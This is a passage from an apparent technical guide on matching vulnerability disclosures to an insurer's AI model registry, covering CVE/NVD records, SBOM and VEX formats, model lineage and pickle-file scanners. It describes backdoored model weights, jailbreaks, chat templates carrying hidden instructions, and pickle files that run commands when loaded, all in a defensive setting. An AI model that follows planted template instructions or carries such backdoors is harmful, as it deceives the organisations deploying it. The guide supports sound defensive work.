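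A poisoned model is the best candidate for a CVE record of its own. The backdoor is in the weights, so users would know which model to stop using from a record that gave its name and version. But a company using a compressed copy published by a volunteer might miss the record, because the copy's hash differs from the original's. The company would connect the copy to the original only if its registry recorded the model's lineage.

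A universal jailbreak does not meet NVIDIA's criterion because it works on many models and is not specific to one. Separate CVE records for each model would repeat the same description and usually list no fixed version. An AI flaw report suits this case better. The company could use it to decide what to include in its next test, which would show whether its own model has the problem.

An unsafe chat template can be either kind of problem. CVE-2024-34359, the missing sandbox in `llama-cpp-python`, was a defect in a library, and the record names that library. Fogel and colleagues built a template with hidden instructions that works without a defect in any software. NVIDIA does not discuss templates, but would presumably class this one as tampering. By NVIDIA's reasoning, though, it looks much like a poisoned model, since the problem is in one identifiable file and users can fix it by replacing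 the template. CWE-1427 is a poor fit because it covers products that confuse users' input with the developer's instructions, and here the attacker wrote the instructions. The template would count as a flaw under FLARE-AI's definition.

### From a report to a record that software can use

The GitLab flaw shows how a researcher's report becomes data that a registry can compare with its own entries:

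1. A researcher reported the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme, which rewards people who find vulnerabilities.
2. GitLab, which is a CNA, reserved the number CVE-2024-3303 on 4 April 2024. A reserved number has no public details.
3. GitLab wrote the record. The CVE Program's *Using Vulnogram with CVE Services* (2025) lists the required parts as the number, the affected products, a description and references.
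4. GitLab published the record on 13 February 2025, with instructions to upgrade.
5. About six hours later, CISA added its assessment that nobody was known to have exploited the flaw, that attackers could not automate its use, and that the technical impact would be total.
6. NVD copies new CVE records within about an hour, according to Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. Its analysts may then add a severity score and details of affected versions, which NVD calls enrichment.

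Ten months passed between the reservation and the publication. During that time, a company could have checked its inventory against CVE records every day without finding this flaw.

The record's `affected` field makes matching possible. For GitLab, it holds the supplier's name, the product's name and three version ranges. A program that finds GitLab 17.7.2 in a company's inventory can work out that this version falls in the range from 17.7 up to, but not including, 17.7.4. A re-match for the complaints classifier would compare its PyTorch version in the same way. The description repeats the versions in English, but software cannot read it as reliably. The GitLab record also has a standard product identifier, which the next section explains.

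Information outside the `affected` field is easy to miss. A record for Windsurf, an AI tool for programmers, describes how an attacker can put instructions in a file name. According to the description, the flaw occurs with a model called SWE-1, but the `affected` field lists only Windsurf 1.10.7, so a program that searched that field for SWE-1 would not find the record.

Parts of a record can also contradict each other. CVE-2025-64318, one of the Salesforce records that CIRCL reproduces, covers a programming tool called Anypoint Code Builder. According to the description and the `affected` field, the flaw is in all versions before 1.12.1, but a separate list of standard product identifiers covers only versions before 1.11.6. A program that read the `affected` field would flag version 1.12.0, while one that relied on the identifiers would treat it as safe.

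### NVD's change of April 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs NVD and previously aimed to enrich every CVE record. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog that had built up since early 2024. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than in the same period of 2025.

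Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to only some records. The news site Help Net Security lists the criteria in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*. A record qualifies if it meets any of these:

- CISA has put the flaw in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.
- The flaw affects software that the US federal government uses.
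- The flaw affects critical software as a 2021 presidential order defines it, which includes operating systems, web browsers, container environments and tools for network security, remote access and backup.

All other new records still appear in NVD, but with the lowest priority and no date for enrichment. NIST also moved every backlogged record from before 1 March 2026 into "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and NIST will do so "as resources allow".

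The definition of critical software has no category for AI frameworks or model servers. According to Help Net Security, a library counts if software in a listed category includes it and needs it to work. A library that only loads an insurer's models would not qualify this way. PyTorch may qualify because federal agencies use it, but a less common library, such as one for running GGUF files, could easily have no priority. NIST has not published a figure for AI libraries, so the size of the effect is unknown.

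For these libraries, the company will depend more on what the CNA puts in the original record. That may be enough, as with CVE-2025-32434, for which GitHub supplied the severity score. But older matching tools that check only NVD's list of affected products will find no match if NVD has not filled in the list, and their reports will look the same as they would for a safe library. The company should check whether its tool also reads the CNA's `affected` field and whether it flags records that have missing data.

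NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when a CNA has provided one, so a company will often have only the score from the supplier or another CNA. NIST used to re-examine every enriched record that someone later edited, but now does so only when it knows that an edit materially affects its data. If a supplier finds that older versions have the flaw too and corrects the record, NVD's list of affected versions could remain out of date.

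### What each database covers

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is much narrower than NVD because it includes only flaws that attackers have used. Anyone relying on it would have had no warning of CVE-2025-32434 on the day of disclosure, when CISA knew of no attacks. The catalogue is more useful for deciding which flaws to deal with first.

GitHub's advisories and OSV, a database that Google started, concentrate on open-source packages. OSV combines advisories from many sources, including GitHub, in a common format that lists package names and affected versions. The libraries in a serving image are mostly open-source packages, so their records in these databases should be easier to match with the company's component lists than records written for commercial products. GitHub is also a CNA and had issued more than 7,000 CVE numbers by early August 2026, which one of its staff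 believed was a record for any CNA in a year.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the EU Vulnerability Database, which gives companies another place to look up flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the database is built around CVE numbers. It therefore could not fully replace the CVE Program if that program failed. Failure seemed possible in April 2025, when the US government's contract with MITRE nearly expired, but CISA has since said that the program's finances are sound.

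AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is the only one of these meant to record harmful model behaviour. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, maintains it as an open-source project. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities on its public website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. AVID also holds separate reports, several of which may support one vulnerability. It focuses on problems from a model's development and does not currently cover deployment. Because that count is so small and includes nothing from after 2023, the lack of an AVID entry is almost no evidence that a model is safe.

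| Database | What it includes | Use for a model registry | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD | All published CVE records, with added data for some | Broad search by product and version | AI libraries may have no added data |
| CISA's exploited-vulnerability catalogue | Flaws that attackers have used | Deciding what is urgent | Flaws with no known attack |
| OSV | Open-source packages, from many sources | Checking the libraries in a serving image | Closed products and model behaviour |
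| GitHub advisories | Open-source packages | Affected and fixed versions of AI libraries | Closed products and model behaviour |
| EU Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities, organised by CVE number | A second place to look up a flaw | Most flaws without a CVE number |
| AVID | AI vulnerabilities and supporting reports | Examples of harmful model behaviour | Few entries, and none on deployment |

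For the complaints classifier, the company could rely on OSV or GitHub for flaws in PyTorch and use CISA's catalogue to set priorities. The same databases would cover the library that runs the staff chat model. None of them reliably lists new jailbreaks, so somebody at the company would also have to follow what security researchers publish.

### More records, and new ways to report flaws

The number of new CVE records is still rising quickly. Jerry Gamblin, a security researcher then at Cisco, counted 18,247 in 2026 by mid-April, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives the total for 2025 as 48,171. In February, FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast about 50,000 for 2026, while Gamblin expected 70,135. At the mid-April average of 174 a day, the year would end with about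 63,500, so the pace would have to increase further to reach Gamblin's figure.

AI tools that search code for flaws are one reason for the increase. At an online forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, some participants said they were seeing at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Gamblin argued there that a longer list does not mean greater danger, because more organisations now document flaws and only a small proportion of flaws need urgent action. In AI libraries, the new tools could uncover flaws that have been in approved serving images for years.

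In August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the CVE Program had given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find in certain other software. This authority does not cover jailbreaks or other flaws in the companies' own models. The rules are in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which sets a six-month trial followed by a review.

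Under these rules, a person must validate each finding, and the record must identify the product by its repository or download and give the most usable information available about affected versions, which should help a registry match the record to its entries. The AI company may not assign a number if the supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, the AI company must contact the supplier first, and may publish a record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. A flaw in a small AI library run by volunteers might therefore have a public record within days. The CVE Program asks the AI companies to propose a fix or another remedy where feasible, but users could still learn of a flaw before a corrected version exists. The insurance company would have to decide whether to keep using the affected models in the meantime.

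The US government has also created a clearinghouse for flaws found using AI, called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced its launch on 14 July, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it together, and companies take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder gives the supplier time to prepare a fix, become cases in VINCE, the system CISA already uses for this work. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) reports that CISA intends Gold Eagle to supplement companies' own vulnerability management.

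Security specialists interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises for the clearinghouse overblown, although they thought it could help organisations decide what to fix first. In TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf warned that a flood of raw automated alerts would exhaust IT teams and that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract foreign governments' hackers. Joshua Copeland of Crescendo, an AI company, wanted independent technical checks and minimum standards of evidence.

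Gold Eagle also needs companies to contribute what they find. Shane Barney, a former US government security chief, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that this could be one of Gold Eagle's biggest challenges. According to the National Law Review's account of the launch, the main legal protections for companies that share such information were authorised only until 30 September 2026. A company that wants to contribute after that date should check whether Congress has renewed them.

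Gold Eagle handles reports before they become public, so it does not give the insurance company another database to search. It would mainly affect a registry indirectly, through earlier fixes and fewer duplicate records. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes private projects with similar aims, including work by the Linux Foundation to secure widely used open-source software with AI.

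NIST is considering further changes to the NVD. On 12 August 2026, it published 30 questions for the public on how the database should use AI and automation. Poireault reports that NIST wants a "continuous, contextual, and automated" system and believes that periodic scanning and manual repair are becoming inadequate. Responses are due by 13 October 2026.

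## Matching a disclosure to the models it affects

A disclosure usually names a piece of software and a range of versions, but the insurance company's registry lists models. To find out which approvals are in doubt, the company has to match its software records to its model records. Programmers call this a join, an operation that combines rows from two tables when they refer to the same thing.

For a flaw in a library, the join could work as follows:

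1. Write the product's name and version in the same form as the inventory uses. PyPI, for example, treats `llama_cpp_python` and `llama-cpp-python` as one package, so the program should convert both to one spelling. Programmers call this normalising the identifier.
2. Search the component lists for the product and keep the entries whose versions are in the affected range.
3. Follow the links between records. Go from the library to each serving image that contains it, and from each image to the models it serves. If copies of a model can inherit the flaw, go on to the models derived from it.
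4. Check whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in each of those settings.
5. Record the answer for each setting, with the reason and the date.

A program can search the records and follow the links every day, because both tasks need only stored data. Deciding whether an attacker could reach the code often takes someone who knows how the company set up the server. If the program finds a faulty library in two images, an engineer may discover that one image has the faulty function switched off, which leaves 25 models to deal with.

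When the flaw is in a model file, the program looks first for the file itself, then for models derived from it, and then for the images that serve any of them.

The program also needs an "unknown" status for models it cannot check. If one of the twelve images has no component list, a search of that image finds nothing, and without this status the report could count the image's 25 models as safe.

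### Names, hashes and product identifiers

The join fails if the disclosure and the inventory identify the same thing differently. The company can compare four kinds of identifier.

A plain name, such as "SGLang", is easy to search for and appears in almost every disclosure. But spellings vary, and one name can refer to different files at different times, as the case of reused Hugging Face accounts showed.

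A hash depends only on a file's contents, so it still identifies the file after someone renames it or uploads it elsewhere. Any change to the contents produces a different hash, so if a volunteer compresses a model or corrects one word in its chat template, the original's hash will not match the new file. A hash also cannot express a range such as "all versions before 0.5.11".

NVD names products in a format called CPE (Common Platform Enumeration). The name `cpe:2.3:a:lmsys:sglang` refers to the application SGLang from the vendor LMSYS. CPE names work well with version ranges, but somebody has to assign them, and the vendor in the name may differ from the one in the company's inventory.

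A package URL contains a package's source, name and version. For example, version 0.5.9 of SGLang on PyPI is `pkg:pypi/sglang@0.5.9`. A component list can usually take all three from the installed package, so nobody has to choose a vendor name. A package URL for a Hugging Face model consists of `pkg:huggingface/`, the account name, the model name and a commit identifier. Because the version is a commit, the URL distinguishes the approved files from anything a later owner of the account uploads.

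One Hugging Face commit can contain many files. For example, a GGUF repository often contains the same model at several levels of compression, and all of these files have the same package URL unless the inventory adds each file's path. The company should therefore also store a hash for each file.

| Identifier | Most useful for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain name | A first search on the day of disclosure | Other spellings, renamed models, different files under one name |
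| Hash | Exact copies of a file, wherever they are | Compressed, converted or edited copies |
| NVD product name | Version ranges in NVD | Flaws to which NVD has not yet added a product name |
| Package URL | Libraries from a package collection, and models at one commit | Copies from another source or under another account |

### How different records described one flaw in SGLang

SGLang is an open-source program for serving language models. On 20 April 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a warning about CVE-2026-5760. The flaw was in SGLang's reranking function, which sorts documents by how well they match a query. The function ran the chat template from the model file without a sandbox. An attacker could put commands in the template of a GGUF model file, and if someone downloaded and loaded the file, the commands would run when a request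 reached the server's `/v1/rerank` address. `llama-cpp-python` had earlier had the same kind of flaw, CVE-2024-34359.

A person who read the warning could have checked whether the company used SGLang, but a program that compared version numbers would have had more trouble. An early copy of the CVE record, in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), gives the affected version as 0.59. This was probably a misprint for 0.5.9, the version in the name of the public demonstration of the attack. The current record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), gives `8f3097e`, which looks like the start of a Git commit identifier. A program would need SGLang's code history to determine whether version 0.5.9 came before or after that commit.

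Other sources contain even less information that a program could use. The machine-readable version of CERT/CC's warning has an empty product list, and the security company Endor Labs lists no affected package for the flaw.

NVD's analysts added a product name on 3 June, 44 days after publication, according to the change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026). GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) reproduces both the CVE and NVD records. NVD's entry covers all versions of `lmsys:sglang` before 0.5.11, but the CVE record gives the vendor as SGLang, so a company with an alert set for that vendor name could have missed NVD's entry.

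Only some records for other flaws in the same software are easier to match. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-537* names the package as `pkg:pypi/sglang` and marks every version before 0.5.10 as affected, so a program can compare it directly with a component list. OSV's *CVE-2026-10775* (2026), about a flaw that can stop the service, takes only version 0.5.0 from the CVE record and stores it under the label `unresolved_ranges`, so a tool that ignores this label could miss the flaw.

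When records are this uneven, the program should report a matching name even if it cannot interpret the version. This would have given the company some false alarms about SGLang images that were already safe, but the company would have started looking on 20 April instead of 3 June.

### What CycloneDX and SPDX can record

The company needs somewhere to keep these identifiers and the links between them. CycloneDX and SPDX are open standards for bills of materials, and both can describe AI models.

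CycloneDX treats a model as a component of type `machine-learning-model`. The entry can hold the model's name, version, package URL, hashes and licence. It can also include a model card that describes the architecture, training data, test results and limitations. CycloneDX also lists dependencies between components, and its `pedigree` field, which records a component's ancestors, can hold the model's lineage. The same document can include vulnerabilities and the company's judgement of each one.

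SPDX 3.0 describes a model as an AI package, with fields for its type, training, limitations and safety risks, among others. It also records relationships between entries, so a company can state that an image `contains` a library, that a model is `descendantOf` another model, or that a model was `trainedOn` a certain dataset.

Neither standard has a relationship called "served by". The company could record the link between a serving image and its models as a dependency, or keep that link in the registry. It also needs to record the loading options and the addresses the server exposes, which an ordinary component list leaves out.

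Bills of materials often contain much less than the standards allow. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected the public details of 2,942,466 Hugging Face models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran a generator from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The generator reads a model's public page and settings and writes a CycloneDX file. It also scores each file out of 100 for how many of the expected fields are filled in.

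The mean score was 54.31, and no file scored above 68.7. Each section of the file has a fixed share of the points:

| Section of the file | Points available | Mean share filled in | Mean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

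These add up to about 57 points, and the generator then deducts some for missing fields that it classifies as important. Every file received the full 20 points for required structure, which includes the format name and the document's serial number. Those fields do not help a company find an affected model.

For matching, individual fields matter more than the score. All 97,940 files had a package URL and a version, so a program could identify the Hugging Face repository for each one. The researchers did not check for a file hash or a parent model, so the study does not measure how often a file would support a search by hash or lineage. Only 39.35% of the files named a dataset, which the company would need if researchers found that someone had tampered with a popular training set.

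A filled-in field may also be useless. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 (0.22%) had one with any real content. Other fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 files. At least one developer of a widely downloaded model probably described its intended use, so the generator likely missed some of this information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limitations may have affected which fields appeared.

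A high score does not make a file suitable for tracing flaws. Many of the 269 files with the top score were for compressed GGUF models, which are often copies made by volunteers. The insurance company can supply the most important missing details itself. It can compute a hash when it downloads a model, and Hugging Face's interface provides the commit identifier and any base model the publisher declared, both of which are in the study's dataset.

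### An example with the staff chat model

Suppose that in June 2026 the company runs the same GGUF file of its staff chat model in three serving images. Image 4 handles the normal service, and two teams are trying out images 9 and 11. The relevant inventory rows look like this, with invented account names and shortened hashes:

| Record | Identifier | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Staff chat model | File hash `41c7…`; `pkg:huggingface/modelfan/office-chat-gguf@9e2d…` | Served by images 4, 9 and 11; derived from `pkg:huggingface/openlab/office-chat@70b1…` |
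| Image 4 | Image hash `a81f…` | Contains `pkg:pypi/sglang@0.5.9` |
| Image 9 | Image hash `c302…` | Contains `pkg:pypi/sglang@0.5.11` |
| Image 11 | Image hash `5be6…` | Contains `pkg:pypi/llama-cpp-python@0.3.16` |

The company's program reads NVD's entry for CVE-2026-5760 and converts `lmsys:sglang` to `pkg:pypi/sglang`, using a translation table that an employee has checked. It finds SGLang in images 4 and 9. Image 4 has version 0.5.9, which is in the affected range, and image 9 has a version outside it. The range ends just before 0.5.11. The program therefore keeps only image 4 and follows its "served by" links to the staff chat model and the other models that the image serves.

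If the program had relied on the CVE record, it would have compared 0.5.9 with "0.59" in April and with `8f3097e` later, and found no match either time.

An engineer now has to check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw in image 4. An attack works only if the server accepts requests at `/v1/rerank` and has loaded a model file whose template contains the attacker's commands. The severity score of 9.8 is for an attack that needs no action by a user. No action is needed once the request arrives, but someone at the company must already have loaded the malicious file.

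The engineer can't rule out the flaw just because the company uses the model for chat and never for reranking. According to SGLang's *Rerank models*, which describes current versions, the server checks the model's template to decide whether to treat the model as this kind of reranker. CERT/CC explains that the attacker puts a trigger phrase in the template to activate the vulnerable code. An attacker could therefore exploit the flaw through a file that the company uses only for chat, as long as somebody can send a request to the reranking address.

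If the staff chat model's template contains malicious commands, this flaw lets them run in image 4 but not in image 9, or in image 11, which does not contain SGLang. In 2024, the same file would have been dangerous in an image with an unpatched copy of `llama-cpp-python`. The model file's hash is the same in every case, so it cannot show which image is at risk.

Hidden instructions for the model, like those in Fogel and colleagues' template, could mislead it in all three images.

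### Recording the result as a VEX statement

The company should record its conclusion so that engineers do not investigate the same question again after the next scan. It can do this with a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable claim about whether a given vulnerability affects a product, with the reason. The status can be affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

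In OpenVEX, a simple format for these statements, the result for the three images could be:

```json
"statements": [
  {
    "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2026-5760" },
    "products": [{ "@id": "pkg:oci/image-4@sha256%3Aa81f…" }],
    "status": "affected",
    "action_statement": "Block /v1/rerank now. Upgrade sglang to 0.5.11."
  },
  {
    "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2026-5760" },
    "products": [{ "@id": "pkg:oci/image-9@sha256%3Ac302…" }],
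    "status": "fixed"
  },
  {
    "vulnerability": { "name": "CVE-2026-5760" },
    "products": [{ "@id": "pkg:oci/image-11@sha256%3A5be6…" }],
    "status": "not_affected",
    "justification": "component_not_present"
  }
]
```

The full document would also include its author and date. Each statement applies to one image, identified by its hash, so a rebuilt image needs a new statement. The statements do not list the staff chat model because the flaw is in the serving software. The registry uses the "served by" links to apply the result to the approval of each model in image 4. It can group the findings by image to save work.

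Suppose the company blocks `/v1/rerank` at its network gateway and leaves SGLang 0.5.9 in place. CycloneDX has a standard reason for this, `protected_at_perimeter`. A statement giving that reason would be accurate while the block remained, but an engineer could remove the block without changing the image or its hash. The company should link the statement to the gateway rule and review both together.

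The company might instead give the OpenVEX reason `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary`, arguing that the server loads only files whose templates its staff have read. To rely on this reason, the company would have to read the templates of all the models in image 4 and prevent anyone from loading other models. Upgrading SGLang would usually be simpler.

Suppliers can also publish VEX statements, which may save customers some work. For the SGLang flaw, GCVE links to a Red Hat document that lists one product as not affected. A supplier can say what its own product contains, but it does not know whether an insurer has blocked an address. CERT/CC's advisories use a more limited format that supports only "affected" and "not affected", and the one for SGLang lists no products under either. The company should treat an empty list as "unknown".

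A VEX statement covers one vulnerability, so a status of "fixed" for CVE-2026-5760 does not show whether other flaws affect image 9. *CVE-2026-5760*, a page that the security company Wiz says it generated using AI, lists five more flaws in SGLang that became public on 30 July 2026. Two have scores of 9.8, and the page shows no fix for any of the five.

### Searching for flagged models by name

Nguyen and colleagues at Adelaide University searched for the exact names of flagged models in public code, software packages, derived models and Spaces, which are web applications hosted by Hugging Face. The percentages below are shares of the 16,977 models that Insights DB, a database from the security company Protect AI, had flagged by January 2026.

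| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Models with fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives, of which 43 were also flagged |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

An automatic scanner flags a file when it finds something that could be dangerous, such as a function that can run code when the file loads, so a flagged file is not necessarily malicious. The most-mentioned model in the study is a tiny one with random weights that Hugging Face made for testing software. It has 976 mentions in 350 repositories, about 7% of all the repositories found. Programmers mainly use it in automatic tests, where a harmful model might still matter, but these mentions are not evidence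 that 350 products depend on a dangerous model.

The search could also miss real uses. Some programs assemble a model's name from pieces while they run, so an exact search for the full name will not find them. The researchers also could not search private code. Their figures are best read as a count of places worth checking.

Most of the packages were container images, like the company's serving images. For example, the code of Activepieces, an open-source tool for automating office work, mentions a flagged text classifier, and its developers publish container images built from that code. If a program downloads such a model only when it runs, a list of the libraries in its image will not include the model. To find it, the company would have to search the program's code and settings for model names, or record what the program downloads.

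The researchers also examined how projects load flagged models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories and excluding test files. For the flaws and frameworks they could compare, they found 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model, and judged that 553 met the conditions for the flaw. Of these, 272 used functions without a setting to block dangerous files, and 261 left out or switched off an available protection.

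The result of 553 out of 554 probably overstates the danger. The researchers counted a call to PyTorch's loading function as unprotected if it left out `weights_only`. But PyTorch has used the safer setting by default since version 2.6, so the company needs to know both the line of code and the installed version of PyTorch to judge a particular program. The researchers also did not run the programs, and they caution that their findings do not confirm that anyone could exploit these programs.

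### Which flaws pass to derived models

The "derived from" links matter only for some flaws, depending on what happens to the files when someone makes a new model from an old one.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a classifier whose pickle file contains malicious code. The code runs on the developer's computer when the developer loads the file. After training, the developer saves the derived model's weights in a new file, which normally doesn't contain that code. However, the attacker may have tampered with the developer's computer in the meantime.

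The result is different if the developer publishes an adapter, a small file of extra weights that a program adds to the original, or base, model. Anyone who uses the adapter must also load the base model, so the malicious code would run on their computers too. Nguyen and colleagues describe a project that loads a base model and an adapter one after the other. A registry that recorded only the adapter would miss a flaw in the base model's file.

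A backdoor in the weights is harder to remove. Fine-tuning starts from the altered weights and may change them too little to erase the hidden behaviour. Compression to GGUF rounds the weights, which may also leave the backdoor working. The company can treat every derivative as suspect, but it needs to test each one to find out whether the behaviour survived.

Developers who build on a model usually copy its tokenizer files, including the chat template, so hidden instructions in the original's template would often appear in its derivatives. A volunteer who packages a GGUF copy can also add instructions that the original never had, so a clean result for the original does not show that the copy is clean.

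| Flaw | Fine-tuned model | GGUF copy |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a pickle file | Usually absent from a newly saved file; still a danger if an adapter loads the original | Normally absent |
| Backdoor in the weights | May survive | May survive |
| Hidden instructions in the chat template | Present if the developer copied the template | Present unless the packager replaced the template |
| Unsafe Python loading code | Present if the model still uses that code | Normally absent, because the GGUF software builds the model |
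| Flaw in the serving software | Depends on the software that serves it | Depends on the software that serves it |

The Adelaide figures are consistent with only partial inheritance, but they do not measure how often inheritance happens. Of the 419 derivatives, 43 (10%) were also flagged, but some of the others may never have been scanned. The researchers looked more closely at the 24 derivatives of the flagged text classifier and found that most had no scan results. Only four had moved to safetensors. The rest kept an older format based on pickle, and several of those triggered warnings. A warning may reflect the format the new developer chose rather than dangerous content inherited from the original.

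Of the 3,765 flagged models with a declared parent, 57 had a parent that was also flagged. When a scanner flags a model, the company should therefore also check its parent, since the same problem might affect other models derived from that parent.

These counts depend on what developers declare. Hugging Face stores a model's parent as a `base_model` tag, which developers can leave out or fill in incorrectly. A missing tag could mean that the model has no parent or that nobody recorded one. The company should ask employees where a model came from when they add it to the registry, because this may be hard to find out later.

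To trace a backdoor in the model that the staff chat model was derived from, the program starts with that original model and finds every registry entry that lists it as a parent. It then finds the children of those entries, and repeats the search until it finds no new models. It keeps a list of the models it has visited so that it does not loop forever if the registry mistakenly lists two models as each other's parent.

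## Scanning model files again

A malicious model uploaded to a sharing platform usually has no CVE record for the insurance company to match. A scanner may still recognise the file if its rules cover what the file does. The company scanned its complaints classifier before approving it, but the scanner's developers have since added rules, so the first result may be out of date.

### How a scanner reads a pickle file

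A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows in order to rebuild a saved object. Python keeps the unfinished pieces on a stack. Each instruction takes what it needs from the top of the stack and leaves its result there. Most instructions do routine work, such as creating a number or a list. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, identify three kinds that matter for security:

| Kind | Example | What Python does | Ordinary purpose |
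|---|---|---|---|
| Import | `GLOBAL` | Fetches a function or class by name | Finding the function that builds an array of weights |
| Call | `REDUCE` | Runs a function with the arguments on the stack | Building the array |
| Alter | `SETITEM` | Changes an object that already exists | Filling in the model's settings |

This is enough for an attacker, because the file can import a function that runs operating-system commands and then call it with any command the attacker chooses.

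A static scanner examines a file without following its instructions. For the complaints classifier, it would work roughly like this:

1. Find the instructions. PyTorch normally saves a model as a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside, so the scanner has to open the archive first.
2. Decode the instructions one at a time, without importing or calling anything.
3. List the functions and classes that the file would import.
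4. Compare each name with the scanner's rules.
5. Report any names that break a rule, usually with a severity.

The rules can be a denylist of dangerous names, an allowlist of safe ones, or both. ModelScan uses a denylist, Fickling uses an allowlist, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on its models, combines the two. A denylist misses any dangerous function that its developers left out. Machine-learning libraries contain thousands of harmless functions, and an allowlist raises a false alarm for any that it omits.

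The name of an imported function is often not enough to show whether a file is malicious. Python's `getattr` function, which looks up part of an object by name, is useful in attacks, but many models for recognising objects in images need it to load. Qin and colleagues examined 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found no malicious behaviour in any of them. Most were image models that used `getattr` normally. The researchers' scanner, DITTO, therefore also records what the file would do with each imported function and uses a language model to assess whether that looks like ordinary loading.

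### What to store with a scan result

A scan result depends on the file, the version of the scanner and the rules it applied. The registry needs to record all three, because a new rule can change the result for an unchanged file.

A flaw in Keras, CVE-2025-1550, shows how this happens. Keras saves a model as an archive containing a `config.json` file, and its safe mode is supposed to stop the archive from running code when it loads. The flaw allowed an attacker to run code through `config.json` even with safe mode on. The security company HiddenLayer added detection for it on 24 April 2025, in version 25.4.0 of its scanner (*Model Scanner Release Notes*, 2025).

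Suppose the insurance company had scanned a Keras model that estimates repair costs a few weeks earlier. Its registry might then contain these two results:

| Stored item | First scan | Re-scan |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | `77d0…` | `77d0…` |
| Scanner version | 25.3.0 | 25.4.0 |
| Rules | Released 26 March 2025 | Released 24 April 2025, with a rule for CVE-2025-1550 |
| Date of scan | 31 March 2025 | 25 April 2025 |
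| Result | No findings | CVE-2025-1550 |

The hash is the same in both columns, so the new finding comes from the new rule. If the hash had changed, the company would also have to find out who replaced the file.

The choice of scanner matters too. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* claims that the company's scanner, Guardian, warned Hugging Face users about models affected by CVE-2025-1550 before the flaw became public. If that is right, two up-to-date scanners could have given different results for the same Keras file in early April.

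Version 25.4.0 of HiddenLayer's scanner also began classifying its pickle findings as critical. The month before, HiddenLayer had raised "suspicious functions" from medium to high and lowered "embedded payload" from medium to low. If the insurance company blocks only critical findings, a pickle file that it accepted in March could fail in May with the same finding. The company can apply severity changes to past scans without opening any files, but only if it recorded the findings and not just a "pass".

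Re-scanning can also clear a model. In November 2024, HiddenLayer changed its pickle rules to reduce false alarms, so a file that failed a scan in October might have passed in December.

Changes like these are frequent. At least nine of HiddenLayer's releases between June 2024 and July 2025 altered how the scanner handled pickle files. The company does not need to re-scan all 300 models each time, because a new pickle rule affects the complaints classifier but not the staff chat model, which is a GGUF file. HiddenLayer added the detection that matters for GGUF files in July 2024, covering malicious chat templates that exploit CVE-2024-34359, the `llama-cpp-python` flaw. The registry should therefore record each file's format, so that the company can select the files a new rule applies to.

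A scanner's version number may not be enough to identify its rules. DITTO takes its list of safe functions from the installed version of PyTorch, so upgrading PyTorch can change its results. The results also depend on the language model DITTO consults. With its default model, it detected all 92 malicious files in the researchers' test, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24, mostly demonstrations that did something harmless such as printing a message. A company using this kind of scanner would have to record the PyTorch version and the language model along with the scanner's version.

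One way to identify the rules is to store a hash of them. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes software from researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that does something similar for loading rules. The software checks a model before loading it and writes a digitally signed record with details of the file, a hash of the policy it enforced and the time. In two trials, it blocked a file in an unsafe format and a weights file in which the researchers had changed a single byte. Records like this would let the insurance company find every model it had checked under an old policy.

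### Public scan results on Hugging Face

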